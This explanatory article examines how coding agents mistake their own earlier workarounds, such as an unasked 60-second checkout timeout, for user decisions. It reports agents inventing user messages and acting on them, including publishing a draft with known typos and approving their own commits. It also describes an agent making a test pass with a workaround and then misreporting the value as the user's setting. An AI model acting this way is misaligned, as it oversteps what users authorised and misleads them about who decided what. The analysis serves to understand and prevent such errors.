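# When coding agents mistake their own earlier work for the user's choices

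## How coding agents work across sessions and what they leave behind

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands in a software project on a user's behalf. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The user types a request in plain language, and the agent searches the project, changes the code and runs the tests until the job looks finished. Much of what it produces outlasts the conversation. An artifact is anything an agent leaves behind that a person or another agent can read later, such as a changed setting, a helper script or a line of notes.

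Days later, an agent may find such an artifact with no record of who made it and mistake its own stopgap for the user's decision. This error is misattribution, and how easily it can happen depends on what the agent receives when it resumes work. There is good evidence about what agents store and load, because companies document their tools in detail and researchers have read the source code, but this evidence doesn't show how often misattribution occurs.

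### The model, the harness and the roles

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the program that builds the model's input, runs its tools and stores its sessions. The model only turns text into more text, so it cannot open a file and instead writes a request for a tool. The harness then opens the file, adds the contents to the text and calls the model again. A harness can be very small. One research system in the study, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, a command line, while Claude Code offers its model 43 tools.

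Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle at OpenAI. The harness keeps calling the model and running its tool calls until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. That message ends the turn, but Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine.

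The model retains nothing between calls, so it rereads the conversation each time. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the program sends the full conversation with every request. Codex does the same. OpenAI's interface lets a program point back to an earlier response instead, but Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data. By the hundredth tool call of a session, the input therefore holds the previous ninety-nine calls and their results, unless the harness has shortened it. Anthropic is testing an exception in which its server stores the conversation until five minutes after the last request, but the model still works from the same text. An agent can draw only on past work that the harness puts into the input or that the agent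 looks up with its tools.

Each message in the input has a role, a tag that shows the model whether the message comes from the system, the user, the assistant (the model) or a tool. In Codex, roles also set priority. Bolin lists them from highest to lowest as system, developer, user and assistant, with tool calls and their results sent as separate items.

Text under the user role was not necessarily typed by the user. Before the user's first message, Codex can insert instructions collected from several files, and it adds a description of the working folder and the command-line program, all under the user role. The assistant role doesn't prove who wrote the text either, since Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude and that a program may write them itself. The harness puts the text under each role, and the model has only the role tags and the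 text itself to tell where a message came from.

### What a session leaves on disk

A session is one continuous stored conversation between a user and an agent, which the user can close and resume. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* lists its contents as the prompt and every tool call, result and response. Claude Code writes all of this to a plain text file as it works, and keeps that file in its own folder, separate from the project's code. It also takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the change.

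An invented example shows what else a session leaves behind. A user who runs an online shop asks a coding agent to make a failing checkout test pass. The test fails because the payment service takes longer to respond than the 5 seconds the checkout code allows. The agent raises the timeout to 60 seconds and adds a retry wrapper, a few lines that repeat the payment call if it fails. It also writes a script, seed_orders.py, to create test orders, and leaves it in the project. Finally, it adds the line "checkout uses a 60 s timeout" to the project notes. Once the test passes, the agent reports this, and the user says thanks and closes the session.

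The user asked for a passing test and never mentioned a timeout. The 60-second timeout is a workaround, a change that avoids a problem without solving it, because the payment service is as slow as before. If asked, the user might have been happy with it or might have objected at once. Whether Claude Code asks depends partly on its settings. In manual mode it asks before each file edit, but recent versions start in a mode where a classifier, an automatic filter, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones instead of asking. A changed timeout could easily pass this filter. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, argues that people who work with agents should trust observed evidence and not an agent's closing statement. The user in the example may have read only the closing statement before replying "thanks".

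The project now contains a new value, a wrapper, a script and a note. If the agent also saved its work to Git, the system that tracks versions of the code, the project's history includes a commit, an entry that records a change, its author and a message. Agents identify themselves most visibly in commits. Claude Code, for instance, can add a line naming itself as co-author. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely projects on the code-hosting site GitHub use coding agents, uses rules to recognise more than 50 agents by their configuration files, their guidance files and the marks they put in commits.

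Users can switch off all of these traces, and a co-author line covers a whole commit, so it does not separate what the user asked for from what the agent came up with. In the example, it would apply equally to the passing test and to the 60 seconds. Neither Anthropic's guide nor Bolin's account of Codex describes a step that labels or deletes scripts like seed_orders.py, and if that script is never committed, a later reader has little more than its name, its contents and a date.

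The line in the project notes is different because a later agent will probably not need to search for it. Suppose the notes are a memory file, a text file that the harness loads into later sessions. Both users and agents write such files. In Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes between CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions from the user, and notes that Claude keeps for itself, though Claude can draft CLAUDE.md too. Some agents and users also write a handoff note, which describes the state of the work at the end of one session for use in the next. The checkout example has only the one line, which gives the number but not where it came from.

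### What the next session receives

If the user simply starts a new session, the agent's input does not include the old conversation. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists what Claude Code loads before the user types anything: its built-in instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions (the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first), the CLAUDE.md files, the working folder, and the state of the Git repository with its recent commits. The agent has to read files to get anything else. The old transcript stays on the user's disk until Claude Code deletes it under its retention rules, and in some cases Claude can look up the earlier conversation from the new one.

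When a user resumes a session instead of starting a new one, Claude Code reopens the stored conversation and appends new messages to it. The model again receives the earlier messages, tool calls and results, including the edit that changed 5 to 60.

That holds only while the conversation fits in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can handle in one call. Long sessions reach that limit, and the usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary written by a model. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the steps in Codex. Once the conversation passes a threshold somewhat below the limit, the harness sends the whole history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, which then replaces the history. According to the paper, most popular agents do much the same, although Claude Code first tries measures that take less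 compute, such as compressing long tool outputs. Bolin describes a newer method in Codex, where OpenAI's server does the compacting and returns a shorter list of items. One of these is encrypted, so the user cannot inspect what it preserves.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt Codex uses to request a summary. The prompt calls for "a handoff summary for another LLM" that will resume the task, covering progress and key decisions, constraints and user preferences, and what remains to be done. The next model receives the summary with a short preface stating that another language model wrote it. A handoff note can therefore be written in the middle of a session. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in all of them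 the harness inserted the summary as a user message.

According to Anthropic, a summary in Claude Code includes the user's requests, the files the agent examined or changed with important snippets, the errors and their fixes, and the pending tasks. Full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are lost, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be too. Claude Code then reloads the main memory files from disk and, Anthropic says, rereads up to five of the files the agent had read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Claude Code restores only its path. The agent can therefore see current code word for word but has at most a summary of how it came to be written. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

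According to Anthropic, when a user reopens a compacted session in Claude Code, the model receives the last summary, the messages that the summary did not cover, and everything since. The harness does not reload the summarized messages, even if they are still on disk.

For the checkout timeout, the differences come to this:

| How the user returns | Conversation the model receives | What it can learn about the 60 seconds |
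|---|---|---|
| New session | None of the earlier one | The note, and the value once the agent opens the code; the old value of 5 only if the agent searches the Git history or the old transcript |
| Resumed session, never compacted | All messages, tool calls and results | The edit from 5 to 60, among the agent's own actions, after a request that mentioned no timeout |
| Resumed session, compacted after the edit | The last summary and any messages it did not cover | Whatever the summary happens to include, with the note and the current value |

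### The second request

A few days later, the user opens a new session and asks for checkout to fail fast when the payment service is down, meaning the shop should report the problem at once instead of leaving the customer waiting. The timeout is an obvious place to start, since 60 seconds is a long wait on a payment page.

The agent starts with the note in its input and finds the matching value in the code. It treats the 60 seconds as a requirement, although the agent had picked that number to get a test to pass. It adds a separate check that the payment service is up before each payment and keeps the timeout and retry wrapper behind it, explaining that this preserves the user's 60-second setting. If the service fails between the check and the payment, the customer waits a full minute, or longer if the wrapper tries again. The user also has more code to maintain, all of it built around that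 timeout.

Everything the agent read was true, including that checkout uses a 60 s timeout, but none of it recorded who had chosen that value or why. There were several chances to preserve this information. When the agent changed the value, it could have added a comment beside it or given the reason in a commit message. The line in the notes could have read "agent raised the timeout to 60 s to get the checkout test through", which is hardly longer than the original. The transcript contained the full explanation, and a harness could have linked the changed line to it. If the first session had run long enough for compaction, the summary could have included the value's origin. In the second session, the agent could have checked the line's history before building on it.

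All of these would have preserved the fact that the agent wrote the number, but not shown whether the user wanted it. To find that out, the agent would have had to ask about the timeout before designing anything around it, or mention it in its closing message, where the user could object.

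## What it means to mistake an agent's work for the user's choice

When the agent in the checkout example announced that it was preserving the user's 60-second setting, it treated three separate questions as one. The first is authorship, or who produced the artifact. The second is endorsement, or whether the user knew about the artifact and accepted it. The third is whether the artifact matches what the user wants now.

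Misattribution is the error of treating an artifact the agent made as a deliberate choice of the user. For it to occur, the agent must have produced the artifact, the user must not have chosen it, and the agent must act or speak as if the user had. What the user wants now has no bearing on whether the error occurred, although it largely decides how much harm follows. Small changes to the story of the timeout give different answers:

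| What happened | Who made it? | Did the user accept it? | Does the user want it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raised the timeout without saying so, and the user now wants checkout to fail fast | Agent | No | No |
| The agent raised the timeout without saying so, and 60 seconds happens to suit the user | Agent | No | Yes |
| The agent proposed 60 seconds and the user agreed, but now wants checkout to fail fast | Agent | Yes | No |
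| The user typed in 60 seconds and still needs it | User | Yes | Yes |

If the agent raised the timeout to 60 seconds unasked, calling it the user's setting is misattribution even when 60 seconds suits the user. Nobody will probably notice, because the agent keeps a value the user is happy with, so a count of complaints would not include the error. If the user agreed to the agent's proposal, the agent can fairly say that the user chose 60 seconds. The mistake then would be to keep that value after the user makes a request that contradicts it.

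Endorsement is usually the hardest of these to establish, because people accept things in part. A user who replies "fine, 60 for now" has accepted a workaround but has not made it a requirement. A user who says thanks for a passing test has accepted that result, but not necessarily the choices behind it. A commit or a long silence may show even less. Authorship looks easier to establish, and researchers have tested whether models recognise their own writing, but even perfect recognition would not establish whether the user had agreed to what the model wrote.

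### Where authority comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how their models should behave, including whose instructions count. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users among the sources of instructions, and explains that each instruction has an authority level. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) places its fixed rules above system, developer and user messages, which rank in the same order as in Codex. Guidelines rank below these messages and are defaults that a model may drop when the context suggests that the user wants something else. Assistant messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside other messages have no authority.

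The agent's edit of the timeout from 5 to 60 was assistant output, and the 60 that a later agent reads in the file is a tool result. Under this order, the later agent may use both as information about the project, but neither is an instruction it has to follow.

OpenAI uses the user role for what end users send, but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Any instruction in plain, unquoted text under that role is a candidate instruction with the user's authority. Suppose the project notes contain the line "keep the checkout timeout at 60 seconds". The line has no authority if the agent opens the notes with a tool, but if the harness loads them into a user message, a literal reading of the rule gives it the same authority as what the user typed. Codex puts collected instructions under the user role, and Fei and colleagues found that compaction summaries arrive there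 too. A harness could avoid the problem by quoting such text or marking it as untrusted.

A user can also give a file authority on purpose. OpenAI allows a higher-ranking instruction to delegate authority to text that would otherwise have none, so a user who writes "follow the rules in the project notes" gives those rules authority, whoever wrote them.

OpenAI also has a rule that if the provenance of an instruction is unclear, the model should lean towards asking the user before it takes any potentially costly action. OpenAI's examples involve hostile text, such as a web page that an attacker altered after the user last checked it. The wording also covers the agent's own forgotten stopgap, at least where the artifact reads as an instruction. A bare value in a settings file is harder to fit under the rule because it doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

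OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models' actions have growing consequences, so models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He also quotes a new passage, close to the subject of misattribution, under which a model may consider what the user would want after more thought but should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made". An agent that raises a timeout because the user would probably agree has made such a prediction, and a later agent that reports the timeout as the user's setting is treating that prediction as the user's decision.

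In one of the new examples, the model finds a relevant fact for itself. A user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model has access to an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. In OpenAI's preferred answer, the model tells the user where it noticed the allergy and asks whether to add a note to the order. Silently adding the note and ignoring the allergy both count as bad answers. Mowshowitz thinks the example is poorly chosen, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but he agrees with the broader point. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a similar case in which the model helps to compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. For the timeout, the model could similarly write, "The notes list a 60-second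 timeout. Is that something you need?"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) instead mostly describes the factors Claude should weigh in reaching a judgement, and sets relatively few fixed rules. It does name three main types of principal, the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. *Understanding Principals*, an online copy of the relevant chapter, places Anthropic highest and adds that each type warrants different treatment and trust. Claude's own earlier output is not one of the three, so a file that Claude wrote last week would have only the standing that a principal had given it.

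All of these state what the companies want. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully behave as the new edition describes. Even a model that followed the rules perfectly could misattribute text, because the rules rank sources and the model must first work out which source the text came from. If an agent's note looks like the user's, a model that respects the user's authority will give the note too much weight.

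### Messages the agent writes and takes for the user's

In the error most similar to misattribution, the agent writes a message mid-conversation that sounds like the user, then acts on it as though the user had sent it. This can happen without an old artifact.

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) reports two cases from January. Gareth Dwyer, a programmer, had been running Claude Code for months with its permission checks turned off. In one case, he asked it to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five bad typos, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude insisted that he had written the message, then fixed the typos and published the article again.

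His other case did less harm. Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and adding that he would check the Paris route manually on another site.

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added cases from other people in April. On Reddit, a user showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive Nvidia AI processor, and then claiming that the user had given the instruction. Another person shared a transcript in which Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. Some readers told Dwyer to give the agent less access. He replied that this misses the point, and he is right that access is a separate problem. Tighter permissions would limit the damage, but the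 agent would still be wrong about who had spoken.

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, describes the same thing in agents that work unattended. Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop. Between checks, it wrote itself messages that began with "Human:" and acted on them, including some that told it to monitor the runs differently. The post includes one example from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7.

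A commenter on that post shared an exchange from late March that shows how this error can lead to misattribution. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update the user's CLAUDE.md file. A background agent then finished its job, and a reply appeared that the user hadn't typed, approving the commit and asking Claude to add a new default for future experiments to CLAUDE.md. The user interrupted in time, and Claude said it had made no changes. If the user had been away, Claude could have saved the invented instruction to CLAUDE.md, and a later session would have loaded it with no sign that the user had never asked for it.

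People disagree about the cause. Dwyer first blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why Claude was so sure that he had sent them. If so, the model read the record correctly, but the record was wrong. After his April article reached a wide audience, readers reported similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, and several questioned his explanation. Dwyer added that the problem seems to appear when a conversation nears the limit of the context window.

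The LessWrong commenters mostly looked for the cause in the model. A language model learns from all kinds of text and can continue a user's side of a conversation as easily as an assistant's. Special markers that show where each turn starts and who is speaking normally prevent this. One commenter suggested that Claude misreads or garbles these markers and continues as if it were in the user's turn. Another suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to predict user messages as well. A third worried that the model might have a motive, since inventing a user who permits it to skip a test would let it cheat on the task and still appear obedient. The comments contain no experiment that would support any of these ideas over the others.

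In the March exchange, the user's screen showed the invented reply with the same bullet as Claude's other lines, and the text the user really typed with a different sign. This slightly favors a fault in the model, but the harness may send the model something different from what the screen shows. To settle a particular case, someone would have to check which role the harness gave the message in the stored input. If it was the assistant role, the model made the mistake; if it was the user role, the harness did. Neither explanation is settled, and both may be true of different cases.

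An earlier complaint concerned Claude 3.7 in a chat service with web search. After running a search, the assistant insisted in later replies that the user was "showing" it the results. It also behaved as though the user were uploading the same files again with every message. This is closer to misattribution than Dwyer's cases are, because the assistant had fetched the material itself and then credited it to the user. If the service placed search results in the user's messages, the model had little evidence that they came from its own search.

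These reports show that the confusion occurs, but they are anecdotes, and none of them gives a rate. Dwyer saw the problem several times in one day and then not for months, and he suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. The reports are also only indirect evidence about misattributed work, because Dwyer could look up a few lines and see that he hadn't typed the message, while the user of the online shop has only a number in a file and no message to check.

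### Stale information, forgotten instructions and the reverse error

An agent can correctly identify who made a choice but fail to notice that it no longer applies. Suppose the user asked for a 60-second timeout in March, then moved to a faster payment service in May. An agent that defends the timeout in June is relying on outdated information. A label naming the user as author would not help, and might do harm by making an old decision seem more authoritative. The agent needs a date or a reason for the choice, such as "because the old payment service was slow".

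OpenAI's rules partly address this, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. The request for checkout to fail fast might therefore have overridden the 60-second timeout even if the user had chosen it. The agent in the example wrongly attributed the timeout to the user, and it was also wrong to let that supposed earlier choice limit the user's new request.

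It isn't always clear whether a new request replaces an old rule. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes OpenAI's example of a user who has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should ask a simple question and place the order once the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, it should not ask at all. If a user had deliberately chosen a timeout and later asked a coding agent to make the code fail fast, the agent should probably ask a similar question. But the question is useful only if the agent describes the old rule correctly. "You asked me to keep this at 60 seconds" would mislead a user who never asked for that, and some users would believe it.

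When an agent forgets an instruction, it loses something the user really said. The shop's owner might have told the agent at the start of a long session never to raise a timeout to get a test to pass. If a compaction summary left that out, the agent could raise the timeout an hour later in good faith. Misattribution instead credits the user with a decision they did not make. A single summary can contain both errors if it omits the owner's ban on longer timeouts and lists the 60 seconds under "key decisions".

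The reverse error is to take the user's work for the agent's own. Suppose the user set the timeout to 60 seconds by hand after losing orders during a busy sale. An agent finds this odd value beside a retry wrapper that looks like its own code, concludes that both are leftovers, and removes them, so the shop loses orders again. An agent that treated every unlabelled setting as its own leftover would never credit the user with a choice they hadn't made, but it would delete much of the user's work, so a fair test of any remedy for misattribution has to count both errors.

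### Hard cases

Suppose the user commits the agent's changes to Git without reading them. The history may now list the user as the author of the line that sets the timeout to 60 seconds. The user decided to keep the changes and is responsible for the result, as anyone is who signs a document without reading it, but they still didn't choose 60 seconds. An agent can say that the user committed the timeout, but saying that the user wanted it is misattribution, which is excusable if the commit is all the agent has to go on.

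Permission to edit code also doesn't show that the user has an opinion about any particular line. In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding app has an option that applies code changes automatically. The user asks the model to fix a memory leak, and the fix appears directly in the editor. OpenAI treats the option as part of the agreed scope, meaning the limits within which the model may act without asking, so the agent is allowed to make the change.

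When a user edits a script the agent wrote, authorship has to be judged for each change rather than for the whole file. Suppose the user opens seed_orders.py, changes the number of test orders from 10 to 500 and leaves the rest alone. The 500 is the user's choice. The remaining lines are the agent's, and the user has probably seen some of them. It is reasonable to infer that the user knows about the script and finds it useful, but not that they approve of, say, the customer names in it. If someone commits the two versions separately, Git records the user's edit as its own change.

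An edit can be evidence of what the user thinks about code they left unchanged. If the user adds a message to the payment page that reads "this may take up to a minute", they evidently know about the long timeout and have adapted the shop to it. That is better evidence that they accept the timeout than an unread commit would be, but they may just be resigned to it because they think the payment service leaves them no alternative.

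A user may ask an agent to study a project and write a CLAUDE.md file. The agent finds a timeout that it added to the code earlier and writes "checkout requires a 60-second timeout; do not lower it". The user asked for the file and expects later agents to follow it, so under OpenAI's rules the user has arguably delegated authority to its contents, even though the agent wrote them. An agent that obeys the line during unrelated work has done nothing wrong. But if the user asks for checkout to fail fast, the agent would be mistaken to reply that this conflicts with the user's own requirement, because the user didn't choose this rule and may never have read it. Since the line's origin is unclear and it conflicts with a direct request, the agent should tell the user where the line is and ask about it.

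An agent may reuse an approval given for one task to justify another. Suppose the agent asked about raising the checkout timeout, and the user said yes. A week later it also raises the timeout on the stock database, explaining that the user prefers long timeouts. The agent didn't invent the user's consent, but the user approved only one number for one service, and the agent extrapolated the general preference. If the agent wrote "user prefers long timeouts" in the project notes, treating that note as the user's choice is misattribution in the full sense, because the agent made the note itself. If nothing is written down, the agent has only gone beyond what the user agreed to.

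OpenAI requires a model to keep to the agreed scope until the original user or developer approves a change, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest. In the new edition, according to Clubic, a user may let the model pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking, but the model must still stop if there is a problem with the bank details. OpenAI also doesn't want approvals to expire after every step, because people who have to confirm trivial actions get into the habit of confirming everything. An approval such as "Raise any test timeout you need to" would therefore carry over to later tests, but not to a setting that live customers depend on. To apply an approval properly, a later agent needs to know both what the user was asked and what they answered, and a note that says only "user approved 60 s" omits the question.

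## How much an existing file or setting reveals about what the user wants

When a project has no record of what the user approved, a coding agent has to infer what the user wants from the project's files and settings. In the second checkout session, the agent found a 60-second timeout and wrongly concluded that the user wanted it. But this kind of inference is often reasonable. If a user has typed a long list of formatting rules into a project, an agent that guesses the user cares about formatting will usually be right.

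### The argument from what is already there

For a software project, the argument goes like this:

1. People change the things they own to suit themselves, and leave alone what already suits them.
2. A project is therefore more likely to be in a given state if its owner wants it that way than if the owner doesn't.
3. So when an agent finds a file or setting in a project, that is evidence that the owner wants it.
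4. Unless the owner says otherwise, the agent should keep what it finds.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) gave an early formal version of this argument for household robots. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still whole. If she didn't care about it, she could easily have knocked it over by now, so the robot infers that she does care and goes around the vase.

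The mathematics works backwards from the room. Call the state the robot finds s₀, and let θ stand for how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as unbroken vases. For any candidate θ, the algorithm considers every history τ (a sequence of Alice's actions and their results) that could have ended in s₀, and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all histories τ that end in s₀

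It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most probable, assuming that Alice usually takes the actions that get her more of what she values.

This worked well in small simulated rooms. When the robot had no instructions and found two apples in a basket, it inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more. It ignored the position of a toy train because the train moves by itself. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), the sequel to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, puts the idea in terms of effort: whatever the user has put effort into doing is probably worth doing for the agent too.

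These inferences depend on who could have changed the room. In these experiments, only Alice had acted before the robot arrived. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot knowledge of how the room changes without her. They explain that without this knowledge, it would be hard to tell whether a human had made a given feature. A coding agent that returns to a project has neither advantage, since it has worked there before and may not know which changes were its own.

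Suppose the robot had put the two apples in the basket itself the day before and had since forgotten. It would find the apples, infer that Alice wanted them, and pick more. But Alice didn't put them there, so the robot can't rely on the fact that people shape their surroundings to suit themselves. To avoid this mistake, the formula's histories would have to include the robot's own earlier actions. If the robot would have picked those two apples whatever Alice valued, the apples are equally probable under every θ, so the robot can learn nothing about her values from them.

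### The checkout timeout in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters for the timeout. Let W mean "the user wants 60 seconds" and F mean "the agent finds 60 seconds in the code". Then:

P(W | F) = P(F | W) × P(W) / [P(F | W) × P(W) + P(F | not W) × P(not W)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Before opening the file, the agent assigns a probability of 0.30 to the user wanting a timeout of 60 seconds. Suppose the file contains that setting and the user wrote it. The probability that a user would have typed it is 0.8 if they want 60 seconds and 0.05 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user wants 60 seconds rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or about 0.87.

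Now suppose the agent guessed the value to get a test to pass. It would have picked 60 half the time, whether or not the user wanted 60.

| Who wrote the 60 seconds | Chance of finding it if the user wants it | Chance of finding it if not | Chance that the user wants it, given that it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| The agent, as a guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Either, with equal probability beforehand | 0.65 | 0.275 | 0.50 |

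If the agent wrote the value, finding it is no evidence of what the user wants. If the agent can't tell who wrote it, and thought before looking that the user and the agent were equally likely to have set the timeout, the answer is 0.50. The value is also evidence of who wrote it. On these numbers, a user would rarely pick 60 and the agent often would, so seeing 60 raises the chance that an agent wrote it to about 0.65.

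A different starting estimate changes the results but not the pattern. If the estimate started at 0.10, a setting the user typed would raise it to 0.64, and one the agent guessed would leave it unchanged.

An agent's guesses should lean towards what the user wants, because it has read the user's request and perhaps much of the project. If the agent would pick 60 with probability 0.6 when the user wants it and 0.4 when not, the estimated probability that the user wants 60 rises to 0.39. A later agent that hasn't seen the old conversation can learn that much from the file. But if it has reopened the session and can read the same request, it learns nothing more from the guess. In the checkout example, the first agent needed a number high enough for a slow test to pass, which has little to do with how long a customer should wait.

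### Counting one guess twice

The agent in the second session went from 0.30 to about 0.87 without learning anything about the user, because it mistook its own earlier guess for independent evidence. If it also counts the line in the project notes as a second, equally strong sign of the user's wishes, the estimate reaches 0.99, even though the code and the note match only because the same agent wrote both.

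Journalists and intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, where a claim seems to have several sources but all of them got it from one. In 2009 someone added a wrong release year, 1991, to Wikipedia's article on a Casio watch. The BBC repeated the year in 2011, probably copying it from Wikipedia. Because the BBC is usually reliable, its article looked like confirmation, and Wikipedia's editors found the error hard to remove even though primary sources gave 1989.

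*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, calls the same mistake "false corroboration" and proposes a test for it. Two records count as independent only if each has a known, acceptable origin and the two have no origin in common. The timeout and the note fail this test because both came from one edit by the agent. Two records of unknown origin also fail, which seems right for a project full of unlabelled files.

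*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental evidence of this effect in four memory systems. The researchers stored a wrong answer to each of 190 questions, then either left it alone, retrieved it six times, or retrieved it six times and had the system write a new version back into memory after each retrieval. Retrieval alone barely changed the wrong answer's share of search results. Writing it back increased that share sharply in all four systems, although every copy had the same origin. When the researchers added a verified correction, the copies still crowded it out, and this lasted through 30 further searches.

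Li and colleagues then tried a remedy that keeps at most one record from each original source, drops records that a correction has replaced, and steers the final answer towards verified facts. It raised accuracy from 0.825 to 0.920 with one model and from 0.782 to 0.916 with another. Because the remedy combines three changes, these results don't show how much of the gain comes from ending the double counting. The task was answering questions with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

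An agent may find its own guesses especially convincing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an outside source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible. A model is quite likely to still find a number it wrote last week, such as 60 seconds, plausible today. If a later session runs on the same model, that number may look sensible simply because the model would choose it again.

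### The user saw it and left it

The best reply is that the user could see the change and could have reversed it, but did not. On this view, the user adopted the value of 60 by leaving it in place, so it hardly matters whether the agent picked it.

The reply is partly right. By Bayes' rule, the user's silence about the timeout can be evidence that they want it, but how strong that evidence is depends on how carefully they review the code. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the timeout would survive with probability 0.95 if the user wants it and 0.7 if not, because review is patchy and many unwanted changes get through. Its survival then raises the estimate from 0.30 to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.49), or 0.37. If the user reviews so carefully that only one unwanted setting in ten survives, the estimate rises to 0.80. If the user never looks at the code, it stays at 0.30.

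Shah and colleagues found the same limit. In one of their rooms, the vase was far from any sensible route from Alice's starting point to her goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about the vase, and the robot broke it. Similarly, a user may never look at a timeout deep in a payment module, in which case the fact that it is still there reveals little about whether they want it.

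Recent studies suggest it is reasonable to assume that developers review agents' work unevenly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. The sample came from LinkedIn, referrals and a paid survey platform, so the percentage may not apply to developers in general, but it does show that developers who review code carefully don't always review agent actions the same way.

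The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) give some of the reasons. Developers said there was a great deal of code, and that they understood it less well when they hadn't written it. Whenever they asked for a fix, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One was content to let the agent "just run wild" on prototypes. A stopgap from a prototype can easily remain when the prototype becomes the product.

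### What SWE-chat shows about survival and pushback

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on what users keep. It contains almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public projects, whose developers had installed a tool that saves each session and links it to the resulting commits. To measure how much of the agent's code survived, the researchers replayed every edit the agent made, marked each line as the agent's or as already present, and checked which of the agent's lines were in the commit.

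In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into commits. The figure in the first release, in April, was 44.3%, which people still cite. Between the two releases, the dataset more than tripled in size and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so some of the rise may come from a different mix of users and tools. Agents also overwrite some of their own lines before the user commits anything, and users kept 65.4% of the rest.

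Users also object often. In the Claude Code sessions, they interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

People deleted or left out about 30% of the agents' code, and when the researchers checked 100 such deletions by hand, they found that in 92 the deleted code had not reappeared in the commit in any form. This suggests that users choose what to keep rather than accept whatever an agent gives them, so the remaining lines have been filtered in some way.

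An agent can't tell from the 59.4% average how well that filter works for any one line, because the average combines code the user wants with code the user doesn't want. To use survival as evidence, the agent would need a separate survival rate for each. Suppose, for illustration, that users want half of what agents write. The average would then fit survival rates of 95% for wanted lines and 24% for unwanted ones, in which case survival would raise the estimate for the timeout from 0.30 to 0.63. It would also fit rates of 62% and 57%, in which case survival would raise the estimate only to 0.32.

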